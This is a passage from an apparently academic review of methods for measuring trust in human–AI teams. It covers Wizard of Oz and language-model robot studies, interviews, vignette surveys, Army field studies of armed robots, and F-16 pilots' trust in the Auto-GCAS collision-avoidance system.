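*Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) concludes that trust is important for performance, because low-performing teams trusted the pilot less. In the 2019 analysis, the evidence for this lower trust came largely from one of the 25 questions, about whether people would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low-performing teams averaged 3.31 on that question, medium-performing teams 4.35 and high-performing teams 3.79. The 2019 paper leaves open whether trust improved performance or repeated failure made teams trust the pilot less.

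*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used the hidden pilot to test two kinds of training in 30 teams. In coordination training, the wizard sent and requested information earlier than usual during one practice mission, in the hope that people would pick up the habit. In calibration training, the practice mission lowered people's expectations of the pilot and encouraged them to persist when it failed to understand them. A third group had ordinary training.

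Teams with coordination training shared more information before anyone asked for it, photographed targets faster and overcame more autonomy failures, so entrainment can also help a team. After calibration training, people's trust in the pilot held up better over time, but their teams performed no better than those with ordinary training. Johnson and colleagues take the steadier trust as a sign that expectations had become more realistic. People who had been told to expect failures may instead have stopped treating them as information. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to check whether trust still fell when the pilot became less reliable than people had been trained to expect.

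### Believing that a teammate is a machine

A team with an AI member differs from an all-human team because the AI behaves differently from a person and because people believe it is an AI. Researchers can separate these effects by deceiving participants about whether a teammate is an AI while keeping the teammate the same.

| | People believe the pilot is a person | People believe the pilot is software |
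|---|---|---|
| **A person flies** | Ordinary human team | Wizard of Oz team |
| **Software flies** | Software posing as a person | Openly synthetic pilot |

Comparing the two teams in the top row shows the effect of belief, provided both pilots behave alike. Comparing the two in the right-hand column shows the effect of the machine's behaviour. Comparing an ordinary human team with one that has an openly synthetic pilot mixes both effects.

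*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports on a study of 46 all-human teams that completed a simulated teamwork task. In two of the conditions, the researchers led people to believe that one or more of their teammates were autonomous agents. They then interviewed the teams and sorted the answers into themes. The themes, including how people felt about their teammates and how they described working together, differed with what people believed about the make-up of their team. Because no AI took part, these differences cannot be explained by the limitations of AI.

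In the first of the aircraft experiments, an ordinary participant flew the aircraft in every team, but in half of the conditions the experimenters told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was synthetic. Those told this liked the pilot more, reported less workload and gave the pilot more suggestions, but they planned less and their teams photographed targets less efficiently. People who think they are working with a machine may not bother to discuss what comes next, even when their teammate is a person who could join in.

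Neither experiment fully isolated the effect of belief. The supposed agents were people without a strict script, so they could respond to how their teammates treated them. If a navigator sends curt commands because she thinks the pilot is software, the pilot may start to wait for commands, and the differences then reflect the pilot's reaction as well as the navigator's belief. A scripted pilot would reduce this problem. The 46-team study analysed interviews, so it can show that belief affects how people describe their team, but not how much it raises or lowers trust scores.

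### How far the results carry over to real machines

If a wizard is too capable, people will trust the imagined machine more than they would trust the real one. The aircraft experiments guarded against this better than most because the wizard imitated software that existed. But this means the results may apply mainly to a software pilot with a small vocabulary. Someone who found that pilot tiresome might react quite differently to one that understands ordinary English.

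Wizards also tend to get faster with practice, but find it harder to become consistent. If the same wizard plays the drone for 40 participants, the last few may meet a faster drone than the first few. In a long study such as the ten aircraft missions, part of any change in trust could come from the wizard's improvement or fatigue. *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards of Oz*, a workshop proposal, says researchers have not yet properly explored how wizards affect results. Logging the wizard's response times and errors would at least show how much the supposed machine varied.

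A more perfect wizard does not always make a study better, because real software makes mistakes that researchers don't anticipate when they write the script. Researchers usually plan a few clear failures and have the machine work smoothly otherwise, so the operator learns to trust a drone that is either right or obviously wrong. A real drone may be slightly wrong much of the time, which is harder to notice and may affect the operator's trust differently.

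Participants may also detect the deception. A cough can expose a wizard who speaks through a voice changer, and a typing error can expose one who types. If the operator suspects a hidden person, her rating of the drone is partly a rating of that person. McNeese and colleagues asked participants whether chatting with the pilot felt like talking to a real person. In high-performing teams, average agreement fell from 2.76 out of 5 after the first session to 2.34 after the second, so the pilot came to feel more like a machine. This result is reassuring, but participants were rating how the conversation felt, not whether they suspected a trick. Averages this close to the middle of the scale could also hide a few people who did.

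A wizard can imitate performance, one of Lee and See's three bases for trust. But the operator's ideas about process, another of the three, refer to software that does not exist, even if she never detects the deception. She may trust the drone because she thinks it compares each vehicle with thousands of stored images. Researchers can measure this belief, but they cannot say whether it is calibrated, because there is no software to compare it with.

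Despite these weaknesses, a wizard study can show that people forgive a breakdown after two good phases, or that a teammate who shares information early changes how others communicate. It is much weaker evidence for how much people will trust a particular product. The most direct test of validity would compare the two teams in the right-hand column of the table, with a wizard and working software following the same rules under the same cover story. Any difference in trust between the two would show how far off the wizard's results are.

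### Replacing the wizard with a language model

Wizards most often handled language, which is now the easiest part to automate. A language model can answer an operator in ordinary English, so researchers no longer need a hidden person just to hold a conversation. Heron and Lau (2026) ran a study this way in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, and they criticise Wizard of Oz methods for hiding the breakdowns that real robots have.

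The 29 participants each worked alone in a room with Misty, a small mobile robot, to find a missing robot called Atlas. Speech recognition software transcribed their speech, and a language model determined what Misty said and which expression it showed. In the first task, participants had five minutes to identify a thief among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. In the second, they had ten minutes to work out from technical logs where Atlas was. Misty did not have the answer to the second task, and participants could choose whether to ask for its help.

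Misty was responsive with some participants, offering help unasked, encouraging them and commenting on their apparent frustration. With others it was neutral and mostly just answered questions. The main analysis excludes five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. The table shows the averages for the other 24 sessions.

| | Neutral robot | Responsive robot | *p* |
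|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, collaboration scale (0 to 100) | 39 | 67 | 0.004 |
| Trust, Schaefer's scale (0 to 100) | 59 | 77 | 0.022 |
| Exchanges with helpful guidance | 68% | 84% | < 0.001 |
| Exchanges with unhelpful contributions | 8% | 2% | 0.003 |
| Exchanges that broke down | 25% | 22% | 0.70 |
| Correct suspect | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 | 0.10 |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% | 0.47 |

People trusted the responsive robot more, although overall accuracy was about the same. Heron and Lau infer that the quality and tone of the interaction affected trust more than success did. But the responsive robot also gave more useful guidance and fewer misleading answers, so people may have trusted it more because it was a better partner. Tone probably contributed too, since the collaboration scale covers whether the robot seemed to care about helping.

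When the excluded sessions are counted, bringing the total to 29 participants, the responsive robot's estimated advantage on the collaboration scale falls from 15 points to 7, with a 95% credible interval from −2 to 17. Heron and Lau argue that those sessions did not test the idea, because a robot that cannot hear people cannot be responsive. They also admit that leaving them out may have inflated the effect. The failed sessions still matter to someone deciding whether to use such a robot, because its users would experience similar failures. Missed appointments also disrupted the random assignment, and the researchers present the work as a pilot study.

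A wizard would have unintentionally hidden some of the failures by understanding what participants meant. For example, when a participant asked about orange hair, the robot could treat this as different from the "red hair" in its description of the suspect. Other failures arose because the speech recognition software could not understand the way some participants spoke English. Heron and Lau had chosen a language model that responds quickly. A more capable model might have avoided the confusion over hair, but it could not have recovered speech that the software failed to transcribe.

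The study may have involved some human control. Its main text says that nobody intervened during sessions, but a technical appendix says the system allowed "limited facilitator override when necessary". The paper does not say whether anyone used the override, which is a common-sense precaution with a real robot. In *Wizard of Oz*, Manavi (2025) draws on years of work with robots in care homes to describe operators who step in when a working system is not yet fully trusted. Riek's questions about the wizard therefore also apply to studies of autonomous machines: who could intervene, under what rules, and how often they did.

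With language models, researchers also lose some of the control that made wizards useful. Two participants who ask the same question may get different answers, and a provider may change the model between one study and the next. An experimenter who needs the drone to mislabel a tractor in minute 12 of every session cannot rely on the model to do it. One solution is to let the model hold the conversation and have a separate program insert the planned errors. Researchers would still have to log everything the model said, because it would also make unplanned mistakes.

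## Interviews, focus groups and vignette surveys

Kroon measured trust in RescueBot three times, but only a participant's written comment suggested that some people had not seen the robot's order as a breach. Researchers use interviews and focus groups to learn how people understood a situation and why they reacted as they did. Vignette surveys also rely on what people say, but they vary the situation systematically, as an experiment does.

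### What each method is for

In a focus group, a researcher leads a discussion among several people who have something in common, such as drone operators from one unit. Their responses to one another bring out shared concerns and the words they use to describe them. If several operators complain that the drone "cries wolf", the researcher learns that false alarms bother them and how to word a questionnaire item about false alarms. The transcript is a poor guide to how strongly each person feels, because two talkative people may account for most of it.

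Interviews are better for finding out people's reasons. Most are semi-structured: the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on the answers. An operator who says she doubts the drone's labels for objects under trees can explain that it once labeled a tractor as a tank. Her explanation may still be wrong, since people don't always know what influenced them. In a contextual inquiry, the researcher watches people at their workplace and asks about what they are doing, so their answers depend less on memory.

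A vignette survey estimates how much one detail changes a judgement. Each vignette is a short written scenario, and the researchers vary its details independently of one another. Suppose operators rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable they find four versions of a mission, with these average ratings:

| | Empty desert | Near a village |
|---|---|---|
| The operator confirms each label | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| The drone puts labels on the map by itself | 5.0 | 2.5 |

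Removing the operator's approval lowers the rating by 0.5 points over the desert and by 2.5 near the village. If an interviewer asked operators only whether they wanted to approve labels, most might say yes, and the researcher would miss how much the answer depends on the place. The ratings do not show why the village matters, so researchers often interview some respondents afterwards.

### From transcripts to themes

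Researchers usually analyse transcripts by coding them, which means attaching a short phrase to each relevant passage. "I want to see it before it goes on the map" might get the code "approve labels", and "I need a way to pull a label back" the code "undo labels". They then group related codes into themes, here perhaps "having the final say".

Some researchers take their codes from an existing theory, while others develop them from the transcripts, an approach known as grounded theory. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* combined grounded theory with the Gioia method, which groups participants' own terms into the researchers' more abstract categories. The study produced a model of how newly formed teams learn to work together. Such a model fits the interviews it came from, so it needs testing on other teams.

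Two people may code the same passage differently, so researchers often have two coders work independently and then measure their agreement. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find "having the final say" in 20 of 100 passages, and 15 of these passages are the same. They also agree that 75 passages don't contain it, so they agree 90% of the time. If each had marked 20 passages at random, they would be expected to agree 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.22/0.32, or 0.69, which is respectable but less impressive than 90%. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the codes consistently, but they may have misunderstood what people meant in the same way.

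Coders can also discuss each difference until they agree. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, with a written survey of 12 people with military command experience. The two lead researchers separately reduced each answer to a short phrase, then agreed on a single list of themes and matched the answers to it. The team used the same procedure in a companion survey of researchers, inviting 19 people and receiving eight complete responses. Discussion can correct careless readings of the answers, but without a figure for how often the coders agreed beforehand, readers can't tell how much of the list came from negotiation.

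People may not mention an opinion they hold, so the number who mention a theme is a poor measure of how common an opinion is. In the military survey, McCarthy and colleagues asked an open question about what would make people trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Only two of the 12 respondents mentioned its ability to signal that a problem was beyond it. But when the same 12 rated, from 1 to 5, a statement that such a teammate must warn people when it is likely to fail, the average was 4.25. At least eight of them must have chosen 4 or 5. Most of them evidently wanted warnings but didn't think of them when answering the open question.

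Small samples add to the problem. The most common theme in the answers about trust was understanding how the agent makes decisions, which three of the 12 people mentioned. All 12 worked for Sonalysts, the company that ran the survey. Even if they had been a random sample of officers, the result would be compatible with anything from about 5% to 57% of all officers giving that answer. Interviewers generally choose people for what they can explain, and stop when new interviews add little, so their samples are not designed for estimating percentages.

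### What people say about control

In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman and her colleagues asked 103 people to judge ten vignettes about an AI teammate's level of autonomy in incident response, the work of dealing with emergencies such as cyber-attacks. They then interviewed 22 of the participants. They concluded that designers can set the AI's autonomy according to the team's phase of work. It can be fixed in advance where procedures are formal and tasks are predictable, but less defined work needs more human oversight.

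This finding suggests that the phase of work could also trigger adaptive autonomy, besides the person's own choice and the machine's estimate of her workload. Both the person and the machine can identify the phase. The search drone might label vehicles by itself during a routine sweep and ask for approval once the unit comes under fire. The operator could learn this rule in training, so the change should surprise her less than one triggered by her pulse.

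The rule has two problems. First, emergencies often begin during routine work, so the drone may have the most freedom just as the situation stops being routine. Second, Bainbridge expected people to lose their attention and skills during predictable work, so an operator who has done nothing during the sweep may be unready when the drone's actions start to need approval. The vignettes show which arrangement people find acceptable, but not whether they would perform well under it.

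*Adapt and Overcome* also concludes that the AI should adapt dynamically, in a human-like way. This may conflict with fixing its autonomy by phase. People welcome a colleague who notices they are struggling and helps without being asked, partly because people are good at reading one another. A drone that did the same might be harder to predict than one whose autonomy is fixed for each phase.

In 2024, Hauptman's group followed this study with twelve contextual inquiries among professionals in two kinds of team. They found that how much autonomy an AI should have depends partly on how closely its role is tied to the roles of the people around it. A drone that feeds a map used by gunners needs closer control than one that adds footage to an archive, where mistakes can be corrected later, even if both tasks are equally routine. Formal procedures are therefore not enough to justify high autonomy,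 because a predictable task can still have dangerous consequences for the next person in the workflow.

A few respondents made the clearest demands for control in the 2023 military survey. One preferred "in the loop" to "on the loop" and wrote that decisions about weapons, navigation and anything that might injure or kill "need to always have a 'human' component". Another wrote that the law would never allow an autonomous teammate to replace a person in controlling fire. Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban, so this answer shows what an experienced officer believed or expected but is not a reliable account of the rules.

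The respondents agreed most strongly that autonomous teammates must report their progress and any changes in their state (4.67 out of 5), and next that they must accept guidance as priorities change (4.50). These come close to observability and directability, two requirements of coactive design. The respondents disagreed most about whether people and machines should be able to swap roles. The most common answer was "disagree", but at least one person chose each of the other points on the scale.

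### What people say about trust

Trust questionnaires can only cover qualities that researchers have already thought of. In *Getting Along With Autonomous Teammates*, Duan, Weng and colleagues (2024) instead analysed interviews from an eight-hour experiment in an aircraft simulator to find the social, emotional and teamwork-related qualities people want in an autonomous teammate before they will trust it. The interviewees had spent far longer with the teammate than participants in most of the experiments described so far, so they were less likely to be reacting to a first impression.

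Interviews of this kind can also show whether people expect benevolence from a machine. If operators say without prompting that they want the drone to "look out for" them, the idea of a benevolent drone means something to them, whether or not a drone can be benevolent. But asking what makes a good teammate encourages people to describe a good human colleague, so the answers have to be interpreted in light of how the questions were worded.

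Trust can also spread from one teammate to another. *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team of people and AI. They were asked how trust or distrust spreads among the members. If an operator's rating of the drone falls in minute 30, the cause might be a wrong label or the gunner's remark that the drone is useless. She can tell an interviewer about the remark if she noticed that it influenced her. To detect influence she did not notice, researchers could have an actor play the gunner and praise the drone in some sessions and criticise it in others.

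*Understanding Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) argues that research on broken and repaired trust has plenty of quantitative data but too little on what people experience. It therefore uses mixed methods, combining measurements with people's own accounts. Kroon's average ratings, for example, could not show which people rejected RescueBot's promise and which thought nothing had gone wrong.

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports on semi-structured interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves almost as parents of a developing machine. While the machine was still learning, they would feel responsible for what it did, and unethical behaviour might not reduce their trust. Once they considered it mature, the same behaviour would probably reduce it. A drop in trust after a failure can therefore mean different things at different times, and steady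 trust may mean that the pilot has excused the machine rather than judged it correctly.

To trust the machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they worried that they might not be able to. They were ready to accept responsibility but doubted that they would have the understanding that the tracing condition for meaningful human control also requires.

Fourteen interviews can't show how common this attitude is or which features of a machine produce it. A vignette survey is better suited to identifying those features. For Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 US service members each read nine randomised scenarios about AI-enhanced military technology and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5, producing more than 800 ratings. The researcher could compare ratings from the same person, which reduced the effect of differences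 in how people use the scale.

Several hundred ratings from 100 people contain less information about the overall level of trust than ratings from several hundred people would. If *n* people each rate *m* vignettes and two ratings by the same person correlate at *ρ*, the ratings are worth roughly

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 100 people, nine vignettes and a correlation of 0.4, that is 900/4.2, or about 214. Nor do more vignettes make the sample more typical. The author calls it a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, so its averages should not be read as the opinion of American forces.

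### An AI called a teammate

Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, used vignettes to test whether people feel closer to an AI introduced as a teammate. They recruited 484 people online and kept 217 after exclusions. Participants imagined a working day in recruitment or research with an assistant. For 150 of them, the assistant was an AI presented as either a tool or a teammate. They then rated the AI's role, their trust in it and team cohesion, the sense of belonging together as a unit.

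| Average rating of the AI | "Tool" vignette | "Teammate" vignette |
|---|---|---|
| As a teammate (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.68 |
| As a tool (1 to 5) | 4.57 | 4.48 |
| From tool (1) to teammate (100) | 27.7 | 30.6 |

None of the differences was significant, and both groups saw the AI mainly as a tool. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the vignettes were too similar. The teammate version mentioned communication and interdependence but left out emotion. The published figures have some inconsistencies. The two groups add up to 146 people instead of 150, and both groups' averages for the AI as a tool are higher than the reported overall average of 4.32.

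In the random comparison, the teammate vignette moved people 3.3 points towards "teammate" on the 100-point scale, after adjustment for gender and experience with AI. The 95% confidence interval was roughly −5 to 11, so an effect larger than about 11 points is unlikely for these vignettes. Framing can still matter in other settings. It changed how people communicated in the experiment by Walliser and colleagues, where participants worked with their partner instead of only reading about one, as Hoffmann's did.

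Since the framing had failed, Hoffmann and colleagues compared participants by how they themselves saw the AI. Those who saw it more as a teammate reported more cohesion, with a correlation of 0.80. But participants were not randomly assigned to these views, so the correlation has several possible explanations. Perhaps seeing the AI as a teammate creates cohesion, or perhaps people who feel close to it then call it a teammate. People enthusiastic about technology might also give high ratings on both scales.

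The items on the two scales also mean nearly the same thing. One teammate item reads "The AI and I together form a social unit", and one cohesion item reads "I have a good relationship with the AI". The scales' reliabilities are 0.83 and 0.92, so correcting for random error would put the correlation between them at about 0.92. With so much overlap, the scales are unlikely to measure two separate attitudes, one causing the other.

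Hoffmann and colleagues also report that trust moderates the link, meaning that seeing the AI as a teammate goes with more cohesion among people who trust it than among people who do not. The figures they give for this look more like a direct link between trust and cohesion. With the perceived role held constant, the strength of that direct link is

β = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / (1 − *r*₃²)

where *r*₁ is the correlation of trust with cohesion, *r*₂ that of role with cohesion, and *r*₃ that of role with trust. The published correlations give these values:

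| Measure of the AI's role | Direct link, calculated | Moderation, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate scale | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Tool scale | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Tool-to-teammate scale | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The close match suggests that the analysis did not separate the two. The safer conclusion is only that people who trusted the imagined AI more also felt more cohesion with it.

Ratings of the AI as a tool and as a teammate correlated at only −0.21, so many people did not treat the two as opposites. Seeing the AI as a tool was also almost uncorrelated with trusting it (−0.01). On this evidence, employers who want staff to trust a system have no reason to stop calling it a tool.

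### Answers about machines people have not used

Most people who answer these questions have never worked with an AI teammate. McCarthy and colleagues say their military respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents. Five of the 12 used no autonomous systems, and others mentioned car safety systems or computer games. Their demand for a human decision over weapons is partly a moral judgement, which doesn't require experience with AI, but predicting what would make them trust a drone does, so those predictions may change after a month with one.

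A written scenario also draws attention to details that people may overlook at work. A vignette states that the drone acts without approval, so readers react to that fact. In Verhagen's firefighting experiment, almost half the participants noticed no difference between the two robots, although one made far more decisions itself. A vignette survey might have found strong opinions about that difference.

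People may also misjudge how much control they have. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes research on a pursuit task in which implicit guidance improved performance and made people feel more autonomous. Someone guided this way may tell an interviewer that she felt in charge. If researchers want to know more than how much control people felt they had, they also need a record of who made each decision. The same review reports that people often find work with AI less meaningful and motivating than work with another person, and their own accounts are the best evidence available on that question.

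Group pressure affects focus groups most. If the commander says early on that the drone is excellent, an operator may keep her doubts to herself, and the transcript will show agreement. Researchers can separate soldiers by rank or have everyone write down an opinion before the discussion. Some pressure remains even when answers are private. The military survey came from the respondents' own employer, and one respondent began an answer by addressing the lead researcher by his first name.

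Experts may also answer a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. McCarthy and colleagues wanted advice on a simulator for studying human-AI teams, and used a planned military network linking sensors from every service as their example. Many respondents instead discussed how to test that network, and five of the 12 could not say how its teams were organised. Reading the answers in full revealed the misunderstanding, which counting them would have missed. An interviewer could have corrected it after the first reply.

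## Field studies with soldiers and pilots

The people in field studies, usually soldiers or pilots, have handled autonomous machines in training or in service, unlike most of the officers surveyed by McCarthy and colleagues. Such studies are rare, and Wischnewski and colleagues' review of trust calibration included none.

### Armed robots in Army exercises

In 2023 the US Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that military AI is trustworthy. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on the task of measuring soldiers' trust in armed systems. The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six kinds of event (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

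| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, with the robots expected by 2030, and with those expected by 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Handled drones, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
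| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or trained with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The later events drew on the earlier ones. The virtual environment used terrain and scenarios from the table-top exercise, and the researchers added the errors that operators and machines had made in that exercise and in the mock battles. Including these observed errors partly solves a problem of Wizard of Oz studies, in which the machine usually fails only in ways the researchers thought of beforehand.

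During the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust in an armed drone before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after the larger company missions. These ratings can show whether the trust soldiers gain in training lasts when they use the drone in the field. The researchers also spent a month with the soldiers. They attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, clipped body cameras to the operators and filmed them planning missions, flying the drone and reviewing the results. If an operator's rating fell after a mission, the recordings might show what had gone wrong.

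The live-fire events were meant to test how performance affects trust. The researchers split the 18 drone operators into three groups, which used the drone with varying success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators adjusted the weapon's aim and completed a round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues reasonably count the broken drones as important evidence about trust, because soldiers have to decide whether to carry such equipment into battle. But the breakdowns make the planned comparison harder to interpret. A soldier whose drone hit its targets might still rate it badly because it broke, and the rating would then reflect the airframe more than the software. The groups also had only six people each, so a standard comparison of two groups would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference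 only if it were about 1.8 standard deviations or more. If ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, that would be a difference of nearly two points.

The 2025 paper gives no trust scores from any of the six events, so it is still unknown how much the 114 soldiers trusted the machines. The researchers were still processing and analysing the data, and expected future funding to support a full interpretation.

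### Questions about a battle buddy

The laboratory knew the scales by Jian, Schaefer and Wojton but thought them too general for weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues point out that the data behind them came mainly from civilians, or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' work. They also argue that the stress of battle makes questions of trust more pressing, and that a weapon's mistakes have more extreme consequences than ordinary automation's. These are good reasons to test the old scales on soldiers, but they don't show that the scales would fail, and the paper does not compare soldiers' answers on the old and new questions.

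To write new questions, the researchers consulted experts at the West Point military academy, including a major and a sergeant first class with long experience of military schools. The questionnaire let soldiers choose between the AI and a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier who looks out for them and whom they look out for, and explain each choice. It asked about life-or-death actions: staying concealed, avoiding fire on one's own side, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. Some questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and others were true-or-false or short-answer.

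Asking a soldier to compare a drone with a comrade is more concrete than asking whether she agrees that "The system is dependable", but it measures something slightly different. She may consider the drone excellent and still prefer her comrade, or consider it poor and prefer it to a comrade she thinks is worse. Her choice may predict well which of them she would ask to guard her flank, but it is a poor measure of whether her trust in the drone is calibrated, because it also depends on what she thinks of the comrade.

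The researchers ran a factor analysis on answers from the mock battles, the engineering event and the virtual environment. It produced four factors:

1. whether the device works and follows the mission plan,
2. whether it is negligent or dangerous,
3. how it compares with a soldier,
4. a group of positive questions about trust, which loaded negatively.

Mezzacappa and colleagues call the fourth factor odd and conclude that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

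The negative loadings may not be a fault, since a factor's direction is arbitrary and reversing the sign of all its loadings leaves the fit unchanged. A more striking result is that the positive questions about trust separated from those about whether the device works. The fourth factor may be the attitude of trust and the first two the reasons for it, much as Lee and See distinguish trust from its bases. The data are too limited to settle this, because the three events involved 67 soldiers, some of whom answered several times and about different machines. A factor could therefore partly reflect differences between a drone and a four-legged robot.

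Mezzacappa's 2025 conference slides, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, list only the first two factors. The abstract of the 2025 paper also says that the laboratory has created an instrument for assessing trust in AI weapons, but doesn't mention the doubts. The full results are worth reading before using the questionnaire.

### What soldiers want to control

The same laboratory surveyed soldiers about what they would accept from autonomous weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises four questionnaires that soldiers filled in at exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. The largest had 140 respondents and the smallest ten.

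Some soldiers would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, others would use one if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify and attack targets by itself. The soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and finding targets. They expected the machines to make units more effective but did not regard them as battle buddies or teammates. Some thought a soldier would have to stay close to the machine and watch it carefully, so it would save less labour than intended.

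The soldiers wanted to see the machine's status, to know how it had reached its output, and to be able to stop it at any stage of an attack, which would help commanders exercise the judgement that Directive 3000.09 requires. They also wanted control over lethal force without much extra work, and their advice to engineers included "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Mezzacappa's slides mention kill switches and a preference for joysticks over voice commands, which soldiers doubted would work in the noise and confusion of battle.

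The soldiers' answers about accuracy seem inconsistent. In their own words, they asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no risk at all of firing on their own side. But in questionnaires about how confident the AI would have to be before they acted, their average answers were between 70% and 80%. If an AI's stated confidence is accurate, the targets it identifies with 75% confidence will be wrong a quarter of the time. The answers may differ partly because these questions covered several stages of an attack, and a mistaken decision to take a closer look does much less harm than a mistaken shot. Only 32 people completed the two questionnaires about confidence, and Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution with the thresholds.

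They also criticise their own questions for being hard to read and for not separating semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. In future they want to ask soldiers about specific functions of a specific machine after the soldiers have used it or at least seen it work.

CaTE has also published a guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons, which Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues released in April 2025. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026) describes it as recommendations for developing and testing weapons that use machine learning, with an emphasis on trustworthy systems and operators' trust. Mezzacappa's slides list the laboratory's own plans for work on controllers, displays, crew arrangement and override functions.

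### A system that takes over to prevent a crash

The soldiers at Picatinny's events judged prototypes, whereas F-16 pilots have flown for years with a system that can take the controls from them. The US Air Force integrated this system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), into the fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*.

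Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or because high acceleration has made them lose consciousness. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), when Auto-GCAS detects that such a crash is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. It does not require the pilot's approval, which an unconscious pilot could not give. Bainbridge thought engineers need a reliable automatic response for this kind of emergency. Pilots have control over the system because they can switch it on or off.

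The designers followed three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision came last because pilots who found the system a nuisance could switch it off, and then it could not prevent any crashes. Earlier systems had only sounded warnings, which people can come to ignore after false alarms.

Test pilots helped establish when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance by flying towards the ground in various conditions and pulling up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. If a pilot pulled up two seconds before the last moment at which a hard recovery would still clear the ground, those two seconds were the "nuisance budget". The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) can act within that time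 without interfering, because a pilot in command of the situation would already have pulled up. The engineers therefore adjusted the system to what pilots would tolerate, whereas researchers usually try to adjust people's trust to suit a machine.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about an automatic collision-avoidance system. The pilots' most important reason for trusting it was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in tests, and its manoeuvre, which matched their training. They could anticipate when the system would act because two arrowheads on their display move together as a collision approaches. The interviews convincingly explain why these pilots accepted the system. But they had watched it work many times, and one of the researchers belonged to a test unit at the same base, which might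 have made some pilots reluctant to complain.

The main worry was that pilots would rely on Auto-GCAS too much. Engineers designed it to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this type, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them every time may fly more aggressively. If it prevented 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations before crashes returned to their old level. If bolder flying led to situations in which it prevented only 80%, five times as many would be enough. The 98% figure comes from accidents in which pilots had no such protection, so it may not apply to pilots who have come to rely on it.

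Ho, who worked on the test-pilot study, then led interviews with operational F-16 pilots. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. The researchers judged that the pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, contributed to their trust, and they blamed its faults on hardware problems. The researchers had not expected pilots to say that activations did not harm reputations. They had also not expected that the display cue might change how pilots fly. The cue makes the system easier to predict, but pilots can also use it to judge how much lower they can go.

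A pilot who blames the hardware may be right, or may be discounting evidence that should lower their good opinion of the system. A researcher would need the maintenance records to tell which.

Most pilots had to rely on other people's experience of the system. In an online survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, only about 12% (roughly 17) had ever had it activate, so reports of saves can matter a great deal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a training flight and later met the engineers and test pilots who had tested the system. At that early point, it had saved four pilots. Such stories are good evidence that the system works, but pilots cannot learn from them how often it activates unnecessarily or fails to activate when needed.

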